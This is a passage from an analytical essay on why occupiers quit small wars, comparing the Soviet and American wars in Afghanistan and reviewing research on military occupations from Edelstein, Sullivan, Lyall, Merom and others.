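Soviet officials were looking for a diplomatic way out by 1982, when the United Nations began to mediate. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, told Karmal that October that by the following summer the Afghans would have to defend their revolution themselves. He then reported this to the Politburo. According to the diary of Anatoly Chernyaev, a party official who later became his aide, Gorbachev also read out letters from Soviet citizens, many of them mothers, who asked what their sons were dying for.

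Karmal failed, and in 1986 Moscow replaced him with Najibullah, the former head of the Afghan secret police. That November, Gorbachev told the Politburo that the war would last another twenty or thirty years if they carried on as they were. He wanted to be out within two. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the general staff, explained that Soviet soldiers had occupied every part of the country at some time, but the rebels came back when the soldiers left. The army could hold Kabul and the provincial centres, but it had lost the struggle for the Afghan people.

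This reasoning is close to the stay condition. If a war is expected to last twenty to thirty years on average, its chance of ending in any given year is about 3 to 5 per cent. If holding the territory brings no benefit of its own, staying makes sense only when victory is worth at least twenty to thirty times the cost of a year's fighting. Gorbachev was trying to win an argument, so his figure was not really a forecast, but nobody at the meeting seems to have offered a more hopeful one.

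The last Soviet soldiers did not leave until February 1989. Artemy Kalinovsky's history of the withdrawal, *A Long Goodbye* (2011), explains why Gorbachev, who wanted to get out, took almost four years to do it. Soviet leaders feared that abandoning a client would damage their standing with allies across the Third World. They also kept believing that more aid, better advisers and an offer of reconciliation to the rebels would allow the Kabul government to survive. Soviet agencies undermined these efforts by backing rival Afghan factions. Gorbachev also hoped that the United States would agree to stop arming the insurgents, but it did not.

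Gorbachev told the Politburo in early 1987 that a hasty exit would alarm India and the Soviet Union's friends in Africa. Kissinger had made the same argument about American promises. Gorbachev added that the Soviet people would ask why so many soldiers had died for nothing. This second argument treats past losses as a reason to continue, and it is odd in a country where no opposition party could have asked the question. Gorbachev evidently felt he owed the public an explanation even though it could not vote him out.

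### Did American missiles force the Soviet Union out?

The United States and Saudi Arabia paid for much of the insurgents' weapons, and Pakistan passed them on. From September 1986 these included the Stinger, a shoulder-fired American missile for use against helicopters and low-flying aircraft. Many Americans came to believe that the Stinger had won the war.

The dates count against this. Gorbachev gave Karmal his deadline eleven months before the insurgents shot down their first helicopters with Stingers. He set the two-year limit about seven weeks after those first shootdowns, when the missile had barely begun to affect the war. In *The Stinger Missile and U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* (1999), the political scientist Alan Kuperman argues that the decision to withdraw came first, and that Soviet pilots soon adapted by flying higher and at night. Official figures support him. Soviet deaths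 peaked at about 2,300 in 1984 and fell to about 1,200 in 1987, the first full year of Stingers.

Stingers may have lowered the chance of a Soviet victory even as the death toll fell, because pilots who stay out of range are safer but give less help to the troops below. The missiles may also have discouraged anyone who wanted to drop the timetable. The less spectacular foreign aid before 1986 probably mattered more, because it kept the insurgents fighting long enough for Gorbachev to conclude that he could not beat them.

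### The American war

The Taliban, an Islamist movement that ruled most of Afghanistan by 2001, sheltered al-Qaeda, the group behind the attacks of 11 September. The United States invaded in October and, with Afghan militias, drove the Taliban from power within weeks. In his 2005 book, Arreguín-Toft counted this as an American victory in 2002, although the war continued until 2021. He used his theory to explain how the United States had won in a few months when the Soviet Union had lost after a decade.

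This is a bigger problem for his coding than for his theory. In 2001 the Taliban tried to hold cities against a direct attack, and he expects the weak side to lose that kind of war. They then regrouped across the border and took up guerrilla warfare, which he expects to work. He mistakenly coded the end of the first phase as the end of the war.

The fullest official account of the American effort is the *Final Report* (2025) of the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), a watchdog that Congress set up in 2008 and closed in January 2026. The report describes how a limited mission against al-Qaeda grew into an attempt to build a democracy. The Americans reasoned that a government that provided security, courts, schools and roads would win people's loyalty, depriving the Taliban of support and al-Qaeda of its refuge.

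| | Soviet war, 1979–89 | American war, 2001–21 |
|---|---|---|
| Occupier's soldiers killed | About 14,000 | More than 2,450 |
| Average per year | About 1,500 | About 120 |
| Peak force | Just over 100,000 | About 100,000 |
| Client's survival | Three years after the last troops left | Fell before the last troops left |

The United States spent $763 billion on the fighting, according to SIGAR, and Congress appropriated another $144.7 billion for reconstruction. More than 20,700 American service members were injured. Afghans again lost far more. Brown University's Costs of War project estimates that the war killed about 176,000 people in Afghanistan, including some 69,000 of the government's soldiers and police. More than 25 times as many of these soldiers and police died as American service members, which is strong evidence that some on the government's side were willing to fight.

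American commanders struggled to tell who the enemy was, as Lyall and Wilson would expect of a mechanised foreign army. They relied on local strongmen, who had their own grudges. Nick Carter, a British general whom SIGAR quotes, said that Gul Agha Sherzai, the governor of Kandahar, had made the coalition "flatten a whole load of people he wanted to get rid of" by calling them Taliban. These attacks drove people into the insurgency. The Americans also armed and paid Abdul Raziq, a police commander in Kandahar, because he kept order, although many people accused him of torture and murder.

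Sanctuary helped the Taliban too. According to the Afghanistan War Commission's *Second Interim Report* (2025), Pakistan's refusal to deny them a refuge meaningfully enabled the insurgency. Pakistan could have done more than any other country to weaken the insurgents, but the United States had trouble pressuring it because American supplies crossed Pakistani territory.

Congress created the Afghanistan War Commission to study the whole war. The commission has so far only raised questions, not published conclusions, and its final report is now due in August 2027 (Chaudhary and Jackson, *A Statement From The Co-Chairs Of The Afghanistan War Commission*, 2026). The commission's *Interim Report 2026* (2026) says that it has interviewed 307 people and is receiving a growing number of secret documents, including the negotiators' messages from the talks with the Taliban.

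After the withdrawal, President Joe Biden's administration said that it could protect the United States from terrorists in Afghanistan with aircraft and intelligence based elsewhere. The Afghanistan War Commission asks why, if that is true, the United States invested so much in an Afghan state. Part of the answer may be that the American stake in the war shrank. In 2001 Americans feared another attack on their cities. Ten years later, American forces had killed al-Qaeda's leader, Osama bin Laden, and badly damaged his organisation. The Taliban's stake did not shrink, because they were fighting to rule the country they lived in. As in Vietnam, the occupier's reason for fighting faded before its enemy's did, this time partly because of its own success.

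### From Doha to the fall of Kabul

In February 2020 President Donald Trump's administration signed an agreement with the Taliban in Doha, Qatar. The United States promised to withdraw all its troops by May 2021. The Taliban promised to stop terrorists from using Afghanistan against the United States and its allies, and to open talks with the Afghan government, which was not part of the negotiations. Biden kept to the agreement but delayed the final departure until August. The NZ Herald reported that American commanders wanted to leave about 2,500 troops in place, but Biden did not approve their plan.

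No American had died in combat since the agreement, because the Taliban had stopped attacking Americans in response to their promise to leave. If Biden had kept a force of that size there indefinitely, the attacks would probably have resumed, and he might have had to send more soldiers to protect it. The small force and lack of combat deaths in early 2021 were therefore a poor guide to what staying would require in later years.

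The Doha agreement crippled the Afghan army well before the last Americans left. The United States carried out 7,423 airstrikes in 2019, according to SIGAR's *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023), and Afghan officials said the strikes were helping the army retake territory. After the agreement, the Americans cut back the strikes. In May 2021 they withdrew the contractors who maintained the Afghan air force, which nobody expected to be able to operate alone before 2030. Army units ran short of food and ammunition because only aircraft could reach many of them quickly enough.

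By July the Taliban controlled half of the country's districts, many of which had surrendered without a fight. They took their first provincial capital on 6 August. On 15 August President Ashraf Ghani fled by helicopter and the Taliban entered Kabul.

Six days earlier, the Pentagon's press secretary had said the Afghan government had more than 300,000 soldiers and police. Khalid Payenda, a former acting finance minister, later put the number at 40,000 or 50,000 at best and said the rest were "ghosts", invented names whose pay went to corrupt officials. His estimate is rough and he had reason to blame others, but SIGAR had warned about ghost soldiers for years. On 14 August, when the Taliban held most of the country, the payroll still listed 112,924 police and recorded 93.5 per cent of them as present for duty.

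The Afghan government had not prepared for any of this because it did not believe the Americans would leave, according to SIGAR's *Why the Afghan Government Collapsed* (2022). In models of attrition, a reputation for never quitting can make an opponent give up, but the United States had that reputation mainly with its own client. Kabul kept acting as if the Americans would stay even after they had signed a promise to the Taliban to leave.

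SIGAR's explanations seem to change over time. Klehm (2022) reported in *SIGAR Releases Interim Report on Collapse of Afghan Security Forces* that SIGAR saw the American decision to withdraw as the largest factor in the army's collapse. In its final report, SIGAR concluded that the Americans' ambitious goals might never have been achievable, whatever strategy or resources they used. Both can be true, because the withdrawal explains why the army fell in 2021, and the army's long dependence on American aircraft and money explains why a withdrawal in any other year might well have had the same effect.

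The final verdict rests partly on interviews with former officials, who already knew the result and had an interest in believing that nobody could have done better. Michael McKinley, the American ambassador from 2014 to 2016, said that he and others had talked about a collapse five years before it happened, but admitted that theirs was a minority opinion. Public statements from 2021 confirm that many people in Washington either expected Kabul to hold out or felt obliged to say so.

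### How much voters had to do with it

American voters put much less pressure on their government to leave Afghanistan than they had over Vietnam. The army was made up of volunteers, so no family had to fear the draft, and the government borrowed most of the money for the war instead of raising taxes. No protest movement compared with that of the 1960s. In the summer of 2021 Gallup still found Americans almost evenly divided on whether the war had been a mistake. Few people demanded a quick withdrawal, although majorities favoured leaving and both candidates in the 2020 presidential election had promised to end the war.

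Mack's chain of events, in which taxes and conscription lead to organised opposition, fits this war badly. Trump and Biden could probably have kept a small force in Afghanistan without losing an election over it. They left because they saw nothing to gain by staying. Voters made it politically safe to leave but did not force them to.

The United States also stayed more than twice as long as the Soviet Union, which counts against the belief that elections make democracies quick to abandon wars. This does not show that Americans are more patient, since Soviet soldiers died at about twelve times the yearly rate of American soldiers. Voters may let a war run for twenty years when it affects most of them very little.

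### Two clients

Najibullah's Soviet-backed government survived the withdrawal of Soviet troops. Most foreign observers had expected it to fall within months, but its army defeated a large assault on the city of Jalalabad in the spring of 1989, and Moscow kept sending fuel, food, weapons and money. After the failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, the Soviet and American governments agreed to stop arming the sides they backed from January 1992. Abdul Rashid Dostum, the commander of Najibullah's most important militia, then turned against him, and the government fell in April. Dostum later became vice-president of the American-backed republic.

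Najibullah lasted three years without Soviet troops, but only about four months after the aid formally ended. Ghani lost American aircraft, contractors and troops within a few months and fell before the last American flight left. His government depended on foreign money at least as much as Najibullah's had. In 2020 foreign donors gave it about $8.6 billion, almost four times what it raised itself, according to SIGAR. The Americans had also modeled its army on their own, as they had in South Vietnam, so it needed the supplies and technicians that they withdrew.

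Besides foreign aid, the two cases differed in their insurgents. Those of 1989 belonged to rival parties that soon fought one another, whereas the Taliban were a single movement. The Soviet withdrawal also helped Najibullah, because he could then present his enemies as agents of Pakistan. The American historian Carter Malkasian, whom SIGAR quotes, writes that fighting invaders became part of what it meant to be Afghan. If he is right, a client government's people are less willing to fight for it while foreign troops are protecting it.

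Leaving is less humiliating for an occupier if its client government will survive for a few years, so the occupier gains less by holding out for victory and can leave sooner. Gorbachev spent much of 1987 and 1988 trying to arrange such an exit, and Biden may have thought he had one.

### Do democracies lose because they are democracies?

In a passage that Findlater quotes from *How Democracies Lose Small Wars* (2003), Gil Merom attributes these defeats to a clash between a democratic government and its citizens over what is useful and what is right when lives are at stake. He argues that a democratic state depends on its society for soldiers, taxes and consent, but educated middle-class citizens come to object both to the deaths of their own soldiers and to cruelty towards the enemy. The state could reduce its losses by being more brutal, or fight more humanely and accept more losses, but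 these citizens reject both.

Merom's main cases are France in Algeria, Israel in Lebanon and the United States in Vietnam. They show how educated citizens can restrain an army. But all three countries were democracies that failed, so the cases cannot show that a dictatorship would have done better. Findlater adds that Merom's maxim was also true of the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, which, if right, means the maxim is not specific to democracies.

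The Soviet war also poses another problem for Merom's argument. From 1984 the Soviet army followed a scorched-earth policy. Findlater cites the historian Scott McMichael, who writes that the Soviets could not drive the insurgents from the countryside and so drove out the population that fed and sheltered them. No free press or parliament restrained the Soviets, but they still did not win. Merom could reply that brutality is necessary but not sufficient, since the insurgents had a refuge in Pakistan and the Soviet force was small for such a large country. That reply is reasonable, but it makes sanctuary and troop numbers part of the explanation, so democracy explains less.

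Comparing many wars is a better test than comparing two. Jason Lyall compared insurgencies since 1800 in *Do Democracies Make Inferior Counterinsurgents?* (2010). Democracies do not fight the same wars as dictatorships. They might more often be foreign occupiers, for instance, or have more mechanised armies, and his work with Wilson had linked both to defeat. In a simple count of victories, the effects of occupation and mechanisation would then look like effects of democracy. Lyall therefore used matching, which compares each war fought by a democracy with wars fought by dictatorships in similar circumstances. With this method, he found no significant link between democracy and either defeat or the length of the war.

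His result does not prove that regime type has no effect. Matching discards wars that have no close counterpart, and a small effect could go unnoticed in the few cases that remain. Matching also controls only for differences that a researcher can measure.

Anna Getmansky also argues in *You Can't Win If You Don't Fight* (2013) that the type of government may affect which insurgencies break out, so comparing only the wars that happened can mislead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a democracy and a dictatorship each face ten groups with a grievance, and that each government can defeat the six weak groups but not the four strong ones. The dictatorship ignores all ten, fights ten wars and wins six. The democracy satisfies the six weak groups through elections and courts, so it fights only the four strong ones and loses every time. Its record in war looks much worse, although it is no worse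 at fighting and avoided six of the wars.

The bias can also run the other way. If the dictatorship deters the six weak groups from rebelling, it fights only the four wars it cannot win. Nobody can tell from a list of wars alone which effect is larger, so there might be a real difference in either direction even though Lyall found none.

Her objection probably matters less for occupiers than for governments fighting rebels at home. Afghans could not vote in American elections, so American democracy gave them no peaceful way to remove American troops. But occupiers also choose their wars, and a democratic leader who expects voters to turn against a long occupation may not start one. The occupations that do take place would then be those in which leaders expected an easy victory or thought a great deal was at stake.

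### Division inside a closed regime

When Mack wrote his article, dictatorships seemed to do better in small wars. The occupiers that had conceded defeat in Indochina, Algeria, Cyprus, Aden, Palestine and Indonesia were all democracies. The Soviet Union had crushed resistance in Hungary and Czechoslovakia, and Portugal, then a dictatorship, was still fighting in Africa. Mack accepted that a closed regime can ban protest and hide the costs of a war. He noted that even a democracy could sometimes do the same. American bombing created more refugees in Laos than in Vietnam, but the bombing in Laos attracted much less attention because the press could not enter the battle zones there.

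Mack nevertheless argued that every political system has to divide its resources, and that a long limited war will cause quarrels over how to do so. In a closed regime, these quarrels mostly take place within the ruling elite. Portugal's younger technocrats, for example, wanted closer ties with the European Community and saw that this required ending the African wars. Thousands of ordinary Portuguese, who could not vote against the wars, emigrated. Mack had finished this argument before army officers overthrew the regime in the spring of 1974, which made him look prescient.

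The Soviet war began more than five years after that coup, so Mack could not have shaped his theory to fit it. He was right that a closed regime could lose the will to fight a small war. Findlater attributes the Soviet loss of will partly to bereaved mothers, draft-dodgers, students and nationalists. The mothers' letters did reach the Politburo. But open criticism of the war became common only after Gorbachev relaxed censorship. He had already set his deadlines by then, so most of the protest came too late to explain his decision.

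Mack's argument fits the Soviet leadership's change of course less well. He expected a war's opponents to overpower its supporters rather than convert them. Soviet leaders argued about which Afghans to support and how fast to leave, but the records contain little sign of a faction determined to stay. Gromyko, who had helped send the army in, admitted at the November 1986 meeting that they had underestimated the difficulties. He had changed his mind, much as Clark Clifford had in Washington in 1968.

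Most of the leaders behind the Soviet invasion, including Brezhnev, Andropov and Ustinov, were dead by the end of 1984, and Gorbachev could call the war a mistake without condemning a decision of his own. Trump and Biden had the same advantage, since neither had ordered the invasion of 2001. Elections allow a democracy to replace its leaders on a schedule, while a dictatorship may have to wait for them to die. Three Soviet general secretaries died in under two and a half years, and if Brezhnev had been healthier, his army might have stayed in Afghanistan considerably longer.

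## Military occupations since 1815 and what occupiers try to achieve

The occupiers failed in Vietnam and Afghanistan, but some occupations succeed, and a few meet hardly any resistance. In *Occupational Hazards*, Edelstein (2004) compared 24 military occupations, from the allied occupation of France that began in 1815 to the Israeli occupation of southern Lebanon that ended in 2000. He judged seven of them successes (29 per cent), four mixed and thirteen failures (54 per cent). Four more, in Bosnia, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq, were too recent to judge. His book of the same name (2011, first published in 2008) covers 26 cases, still with only seven successes, according to a review quoted by its publisher.

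Edelstein included an occupation only if the occupier meant from the start to hand the territory back. That rules out colonies, annexations, and wartime conquests such as France, which Germany intended to keep. It also rules out Soviet control of Eastern Europe, which had no clear end before 1989. He left out United Nations administrations and brief interventions too.

This seriously limits what the list can show about who outlasts whom. A ruler who plans to go home usually gets little from holding the territory, so b in the stay condition is small. The list offers no evidence about rulers for whom b is large. Intentions can also change. Edelstein includes Egypt because the British at first meant to leave. By one count, British governments declared nearly 120 times between 1882 and 1907 that they would leave, but they did not fully leave until 1954.

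### What counts as success

In Edelstein's scheme, an occupation succeeds if it achieves enough of its aims to justify the cost in money, lives, and new enemies, and if the gains last after the troops leave. Occupying the Philippines, for example, gave the United States a military base in Asia but worsened its rivalry with Japan. Edelstein used the length of each occupation and the number of troops as rough measures of cost.

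Edelstein admits that these judgements are subjective. The historian Niall Ferguson considers British rule in Egypt a success because it protected the Suez Canal, whereas Edelstein calls it a failure because it was long and expensive and fed Egyptian nationalism. He also calls Vietnam's occupation of Cambodia (1979–89) a failure, although it ended the Cambodian raids on Vietnam, and Hun Sen, who became prime minister under the Vietnamese, still held that office when Edelstein wrote. Counting these two cases as successes would change the totals to nine successes and eleven failures, which is a weaker basis for saying that occupations usually fail.

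Edelstein's 54 per cent failure rate also does not measure how often occupied peoples outlast their occupiers. In his notes on the thirteen failures, he explicitly describes popular opposition forcing a withdrawal in only one case, British-ruled Iraq, which became independent in 1932. In Germany after the First World War, the occupying powers disagreed with one another. In Cuba, the Americans left in 1902 and had to come back in 1906.

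### The occupier's dilemma

Edelstein argues that occupiers need years to restore order, rebuild a country and make sure its next government will not be hostile. But the longer they stay, the more the population resents them, and even a small nationalist minority can make the occupation too expensive. Meanwhile, people in the occupying country want their soldiers back.

He describes how an occupation gets into trouble. At first, leaders underestimate the task, or play it down to win support. The costs then grow, while the occupier acquires investments and local dependants that make it harder to leave. Eventually it must either leave before achieving its aims, and perhaps have to return, or stay on as something like a colonial ruler. Britain stayed in Egypt. The United States left Cuba after four years but insisted on a right to intervene again if there was disorder. This gave the losers of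 the 1905 election a reason to cause disorder, and American troops returned in 1906.

The dates in Edelstein's own list give little support to the idea that success takes a long time. The median success lasted seven years and the median failure about twelve. Three of the seven occupations that lasted five years or less succeeded, as did four of the seventeen longer ones. This does not show that leaving early helps, because occupations that are going badly tend to last longer, and Edelstein counts length against an occupation when judging its success. But France, Italy and North Korea show that an occupier can sometimes get what it wants in three or four years.

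The dates are more useful as evidence of how long occupiers persist. Nine of the thirteen failed occupations lasted at least ten years, even though all these occupiers had intended to leave and were not achieving their goals. Any political attrition in these cases was therefore slow.

### Three conditions that help

Edelstein found three conditions that make both sides more patient. One is that the population sees a need for the occupation, usually because war has wrecked the country and discredited its old rulers. Another is an outside threat that both the occupier and the population fear. The last is a credible promise to hand back power. These are the results for his 24 cases:

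| Condition | Cases | Success | Mixed | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population needed help | 7 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Needed help in part | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Did not need help | 13 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Shared outside threat | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| No shared outside threat | 17 | 1 | 3 | 13 |
| Credible promise to leave | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Partly credible promise | 6 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| No credible promise | 12 | 0 | 2 | 10 |

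A shared threat has the clearest link with successful occupation, which fits the theory of unequal stakes. If both sides fear a third country, the occupier has more reason to stay and the population has less reason to drive it out. This narrows or even reverses the gap in stakes that Mack described.

A promise to leave is trickier, because it can also encourage an enemy to wait. Edelstein thinks people will ignore a deadline that the occupier can break without consequences, while a believable one lets dissatisfied groups wait for the occupier to go. In 1995 NATO sent troops to Bosnia for a planned twelve months, and according to one observer the schedule encouraged the former enemies to prepare to fight again. The effect probably depends on what people want. Those who want self-government can get it by waiting peacefully, but those who want to rule their neighbours have to be ready to fight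 when the foreigners leave.

Edelstein favors returning power in stages, in exchange for cooperation. The Allies did this in Italy from 1943, handing over the south as the front moved north. Sharing the occupation with other countries can also make the promise to return power more believable, since a group of states is unlikely to build an empire together. But the partners may disagree about the occupation's goals, and only four of the nine occupations with partners or international approval fully succeeded.

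These patterns come from very few cases, and six of the seven successes date from around the end of the Second World War. Those six involved a shared threat, but most also followed an enemy's complete defeat, and all had one of the two superpowers as an occupier, so statistics cannot separate these causes. Edelstein also concedes that his conditions are partly effects of success, because people are more likely to see a need for an occupation that is going well.

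France after 1815 is the only successful occupation without an outside threat. In *To Dictate the Peace*, a dissertation on 137 occupations that followed wars between states, Marcum (2015) uses this case to argue that the local elite matters most. Ministers who carry out a foreign power's demands suffer politically at home, so they have good reason to stall. Marcum thinks the occupier should give them a plain choice between accepting and refusing its terms, which would separate determined opponents from those who would complain but comply.

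### Japan and West Germany

American planners expected to be in Japan for two or three years. The occupation lasted almost seven, from 1945 to 1952, and began with 450,000 troops. War had devastated the country, and many Japanese at first saw the Americans as liberators from Japan's own military. The Americans kept the emperor as a symbol and governed through Japanese officials, largely because few Americans knew Japanese. They also barred about 200,000 people from public office and put a new constitution in place within two years. Marcum stresses that Japanese politicians resisted much of this programme, including the later demand to rearm, and that the Americans dictated terms to them.

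Fear of the Soviet Union made the occupation easier for the Japanese to accept. Prime Minister Yoshida Shigeru doubted many of the reforms but wrote that the Japanese should be grateful to General MacArthur for keeping Soviet troops out of Hokkaido, the northern island. The danger may have been smaller than Yoshida thought, because Stalin seems to have left Japan to the Americans and concentrated on Europe, but Edelstein's argument requires only that the Japanese believed in it.

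After 1947 the United States turned against the Japanese left and began to treat Japan mainly as an ally against communism. Many Japanese lost their enthusiasm for the occupation, but there was no insurgency. The occupation was also cheap for its size, since Japan contributed twice as much to its costs as it received in American aid. Japan is therefore poor evidence that Americans were more patient in 1945 than in 1970, because they never had to watch thousands of soldiers die there for no visible result.

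West Germany offers a small natural experiment on the effect of the threat. John McCloy, who governed the American zone from 1949, recalled that in Berlin, with Soviet forces all around, the Americans "could do no wrong". In the main zone, where the danger was more distant, Germans criticised them. This comparison is better evidence than the table because the occupier and the years were the same, although it rests on one official's memory.

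The Americans allowed a West German state to form in 1949, three years before the date Edelstein gives for the end of the occupation. In both Germany and Japan, the promise that mattered was to return self-government, not to remove every soldier. American troops stayed in both countries for decades afterwards, by agreement with their governments.

American troops also occupied southern Korea in 1945, but unlike Japan, it had suffered little damage in the war, and Koreans, who had just escaped decades of Japanese rule, wanted independence at once. The Americans backed conservatives whom many Koreans disliked. Edelstein calls the result mixed, even though the Soviet threat was at least as close as it was to Japan. The comparison is imperfect because the Americans had only 25,000 troops in Korea and had trained far fewer people to govern it than for Japan.

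### Haiti

The United States occupied Haiti in 1915 with about 2,000 men. It wanted to keep Germany away from the approaches to the Panama Canal and to protect Americans who had lent money to Haiti. None of Edelstein's three conditions held. Haitians had not asked for help and did not share the American fear of Germany, and the government the Americans installed looked like a puppet. Smedley Butler, a Marine officer, later described an election in which the Marines found 400 people who would vote for their preferred candidate, announced the vote five minutes beforehand and closed the polls once those people had voted.

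Forced labour on Haiti's roads helped provoke a revolt in 1918, which the US Marines crushed within about two years. By then Germany had lost the First World War, so the main strategic reason for the occupation had gone. The Americans stayed until 1934 anyway, partly to protect their investments. After Marines fired on protesters in 1929, President Hoover sent a commission to plan a way out. Edelstein found few lasting benefits for Haiti or its relations with the United States.

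The American occupation of Haiti lasted nineteen years because it required so little of the Americans. From unequal stakes alone, we would expect a short occupation, since Haiti mattered much less to Americans than to Haitians. But in the stay condition, b can be tiny and still exceed c if a couple of thousand men can hold the country. The Haitian rebels could not raise c because they had no army, no powerful patron and few modern weapons.

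### Iraq

In February 2003, a month before the invasion of Iraq, the US Army's chief of staff told the Senate that an occupation would take several hundred thousand soldiers. The deputy defence secretary called this "wildly off the mark". In 2004, when Edelstein was writing, about 150,000 foreign troops were in Iraq, or roughly six for every thousand Iraqis. The ratio in Japan in 1945 was similar, so troop numbers alone cannot explain why occupiers met violent resistance in Iraq but not in Japan.

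Edelstein predicted that the American occupation of Iraq would fail. Many Iraqis had never thought an occupation necessary, the worst dangers came from other Iraqis rather than a common enemy, and few people believed the Americans would allow a truly independent government. He still thought the United States might do better to stay, because leaving early could bring civil war or a hostile regime.

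Civil war broke out in Iraq in 2006, while American troops were still there. That November, President George W. Bush's party lost control of Congress, and two months later he announced that he was sending more than 20,000 extra troops. Violence fell sharply from late 2007. Scholars still disagree about how much of the decline was due to the reinforcements and how much to Sunni tribes that had turned against al-Qaeda.

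In 2008 the American and Iraqi governments agreed that all American troops would leave by the end of 2011. Barack Obama's administration later discussed keeping a few thousand there, but Iraqi leaders would not grant them legal immunity, and the last units left on schedule. In June 2014 Islamic State, a successor to al-Qaeda in Iraq, captured Mosul, one of the country's largest cities. American aircraft were bombing Iraq again by August.

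Edelstein's forecast was right, and Marcum also classes the American occupation of Iraq as a failure. The American return in 2014 resembles what happened in Cuba, where the United States left and had to come back within a few years. Edelstein's advice to stay looks weaker, since 150,000 troops had not prevented a civil war.

Iraq also fits Mack's argument only in part. The war became unpopular and President Bush's party lost an election over it, but he responded by escalating. He then signed the agreement to leave under pressure from an elected Iraqi government that American troops had protected. That government, like the insurgents, outlasted the Americans. An occupier that has promised self-government will find it awkward to refuse when the elected government asks it to leave.

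### War aims that need the other side's consent

The invasion overthrew Saddam Hussein in about three weeks. The political scientist Patricia Sullivan has studied the difference between those weeks and the eight years that followed. She ranks war aims by how much they depend on the target's compliance. An army can seize territory or remove a government by brute force, but it needs the target to comply if it wants a government to change its policy or a population to obey new rulers.

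Sullivan (2007) argues in *War Aims and War Outcomes* that a strong state's war aim affects how well it can estimate what winning will require. The state can count tanks before a war starts, but it cannot observe how much its opponent will endure. That endurance matters less when force alone can achieve the aim, so the estimate is usually close. It matters a great deal when the aim needs compliance, so the state is more likely to underestimate the effort required and to give up when it discovers the error.

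Sullivan tested the idea on all 122 wars and interventions since 1945 in which the United States, the Soviet Union or Russia, China, Britain or France fought a weaker opponent. Her statistical model combined the type of aim with factors such as whether the opponent was a state or a guerrilla group and whether either side had an ally. According to the University of Georgia's *power play*, the model gave the right result in 80 per cent of the conflicts. Its estimated chance of success was 7 per cent for the Soviet Union in Afghanistan and 93 per cent for the United States in the 1991 Gulf War.

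That is less impressive than it sounds. Always guessing the more common result would be right at least half the time, and the model apparently had to predict the same wars that Sullivan had used to build it. The plain averages from her 2008 article, which the Scholars Strategy Network's *Patricia L. Sullivan* summarises, are easier to interpret:

| Aim | Average length | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
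| Attainable by brute force | 15 months | 75% |
| Dependent on the target's compliance | 36 months | Under 50% |

A later study by Sullivan and Michael Koch covered 126 uses of force by major powers. World Politics Review's *Under the Influence* reports that fewer than a third succeeded when the aim was to impose a political outcome.

Coding wars by their aims may be a weakness, because governments change their aims. In Iraq, the United States first wanted to remove a regime and then to build one, so the war counts as a quick success or a long failure depending on which aim a researcher records. A state may also seek compliance only after it has achieved everything it can by force.

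Sullivan mostly shows where Mack's argument applies, because she treats resolve as decisive for some aims and much less important for others. Nearly all of Mack's wars were attempts to keep a population under a government it rejected, an aim that depends on compliance, so he had little chance to notice that the aim mattered. Their main disagreement is about why the strong side fails. Mack thinks the war itself breaks up support at home, which a better forecast would not have prevented, whereas Sullivan thinks the government made a bad estimate at the start and might never have invaded with a good one.

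Edelstein separates security occupations, which only try to stop a country from becoming a threat, from comprehensive ones, which also rebuild its politics and economy. Comprehensive occupations need far more cooperation, yet nine of the seventeen on his list achieved full or mixed success, against two of seven security occupations. Edelstein suggests that ambitious goals may help, but the difference seems to come from the eight comprehensive occupations that date from the end of the Second World War. Of the other nine, none succeeded fully and two had mixed results, which is no better than the record of the security occupations.

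### When occupied people resist

Edelstein assumes that nationalism turns people against an occupier over time. Kocher, Lawrence and Monteiro (2018), in *Nationalism, Collaboration, and Resistance*, argue from the case of German-occupied France that nationalism can also produce acquiescence or active collaboration. The collaborationist Vichy government was full of fervent nationalists, many of whom hated the French left more than the invader. An occupier therefore cannot predict resistance from the strength of national feeling alone, and also has to understand the political divisions within the occupied country.

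The political scientist Robert Pape claimed in the Los Angeles Times' *What triggers the suicide bomber* (2010) that foreign occupation, not religion, was the main cause of more than 2,200 suicide attacks since 1980. He noted that 22 of the 32 attackers in 1980s Lebanon whose beliefs he could identify were communists or socialists. The Duck of Minerva's *time to put dying to win out to pasture* (2013) objected that Pape used "occupation" so loosely that it covered separatist conflicts and invited foreign troops. It added that he had looked only at places where suicide attacks happened, which cannot show what caused them.

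In *Do Foreign Occupations Cause Suicide Attacks?*, Collard-Wexler, Pischedda and Smith (2014) dealt with both problems by building a dataset that separates foreign occupations from "domestic" ones, in which a group seeks independence or autonomy from its own state. Only foreign occupation had a strong and consistent effect on suicide attacks. Their explanation is mostly practical. They argue that suicide attacks are worthwhile when targets are well defended but still within reach, as they tend to be in foreign occupations. The finding supports a narrower version of Pape's claim, but it is less informative about resistance in general, since most of Edelstein's occupations ended before anyone used suicide attacks.

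*The Intrusion Factor*, a thesis on 263 wars within states, links resistance to the help that foreign troops give a local government. It argues that the troops' presence makes the government look illegitimate and that, because they know little about the country, the troops harm bystanders and create more rebels. This combines Lyall and Wilson's point about information with Afghans' suspicion of a government under foreign protection.

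Simon Collard-Wexler's doctoral research examined the broader question of when occupations provoke violence, with case studies of Afghanistan, Lebanon, the Baltic states and Cambodia. Columbia University says he counted more than 160 occupations since 1900, about seven times as many as Edelstein found in a longer period. Most of that gap must come from definitions, so a success rate of 29 per cent depends heavily on which occupations a researcher leaves out. Louis Wasser is extending a dataset of violent and nonviolent campaigns against occupiers from 1945 to 2020, according to START's *Understanding Resilience in Anti-Occupation Resistance Movements*. He wants to know what allows such movements to survive repression, including whether those with a strict hierarchy last longer. Edelstein's data cannot show this because they describe each occupation as a whole, not the groups that opposed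 it.

Other researchers ask why occupiers leave rather than whether they succeed. *Concluding Conquest* (2017), a doctoral dissertation, compares Indonesia in East Timor with Morocco in Western Sahara. Both occupations began in 1975, and neither country meant to hand the territory back. Indonesia left in 1999, but Morocco is still there.

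## Occupiers with more at stake: who stayed and who still lost

If occupiers leave because they have little at stake, those with a great deal at stake should stay. Morocco and Indonesia both claimed the land they occupied as their own. Morocco stayed in Western Sahara, as this predicts, but Indonesia left East Timor. Edelstein's list of occupations cannot be used to test the prediction because it excludes rulers who never meant to leave.

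### Mack's exceptions

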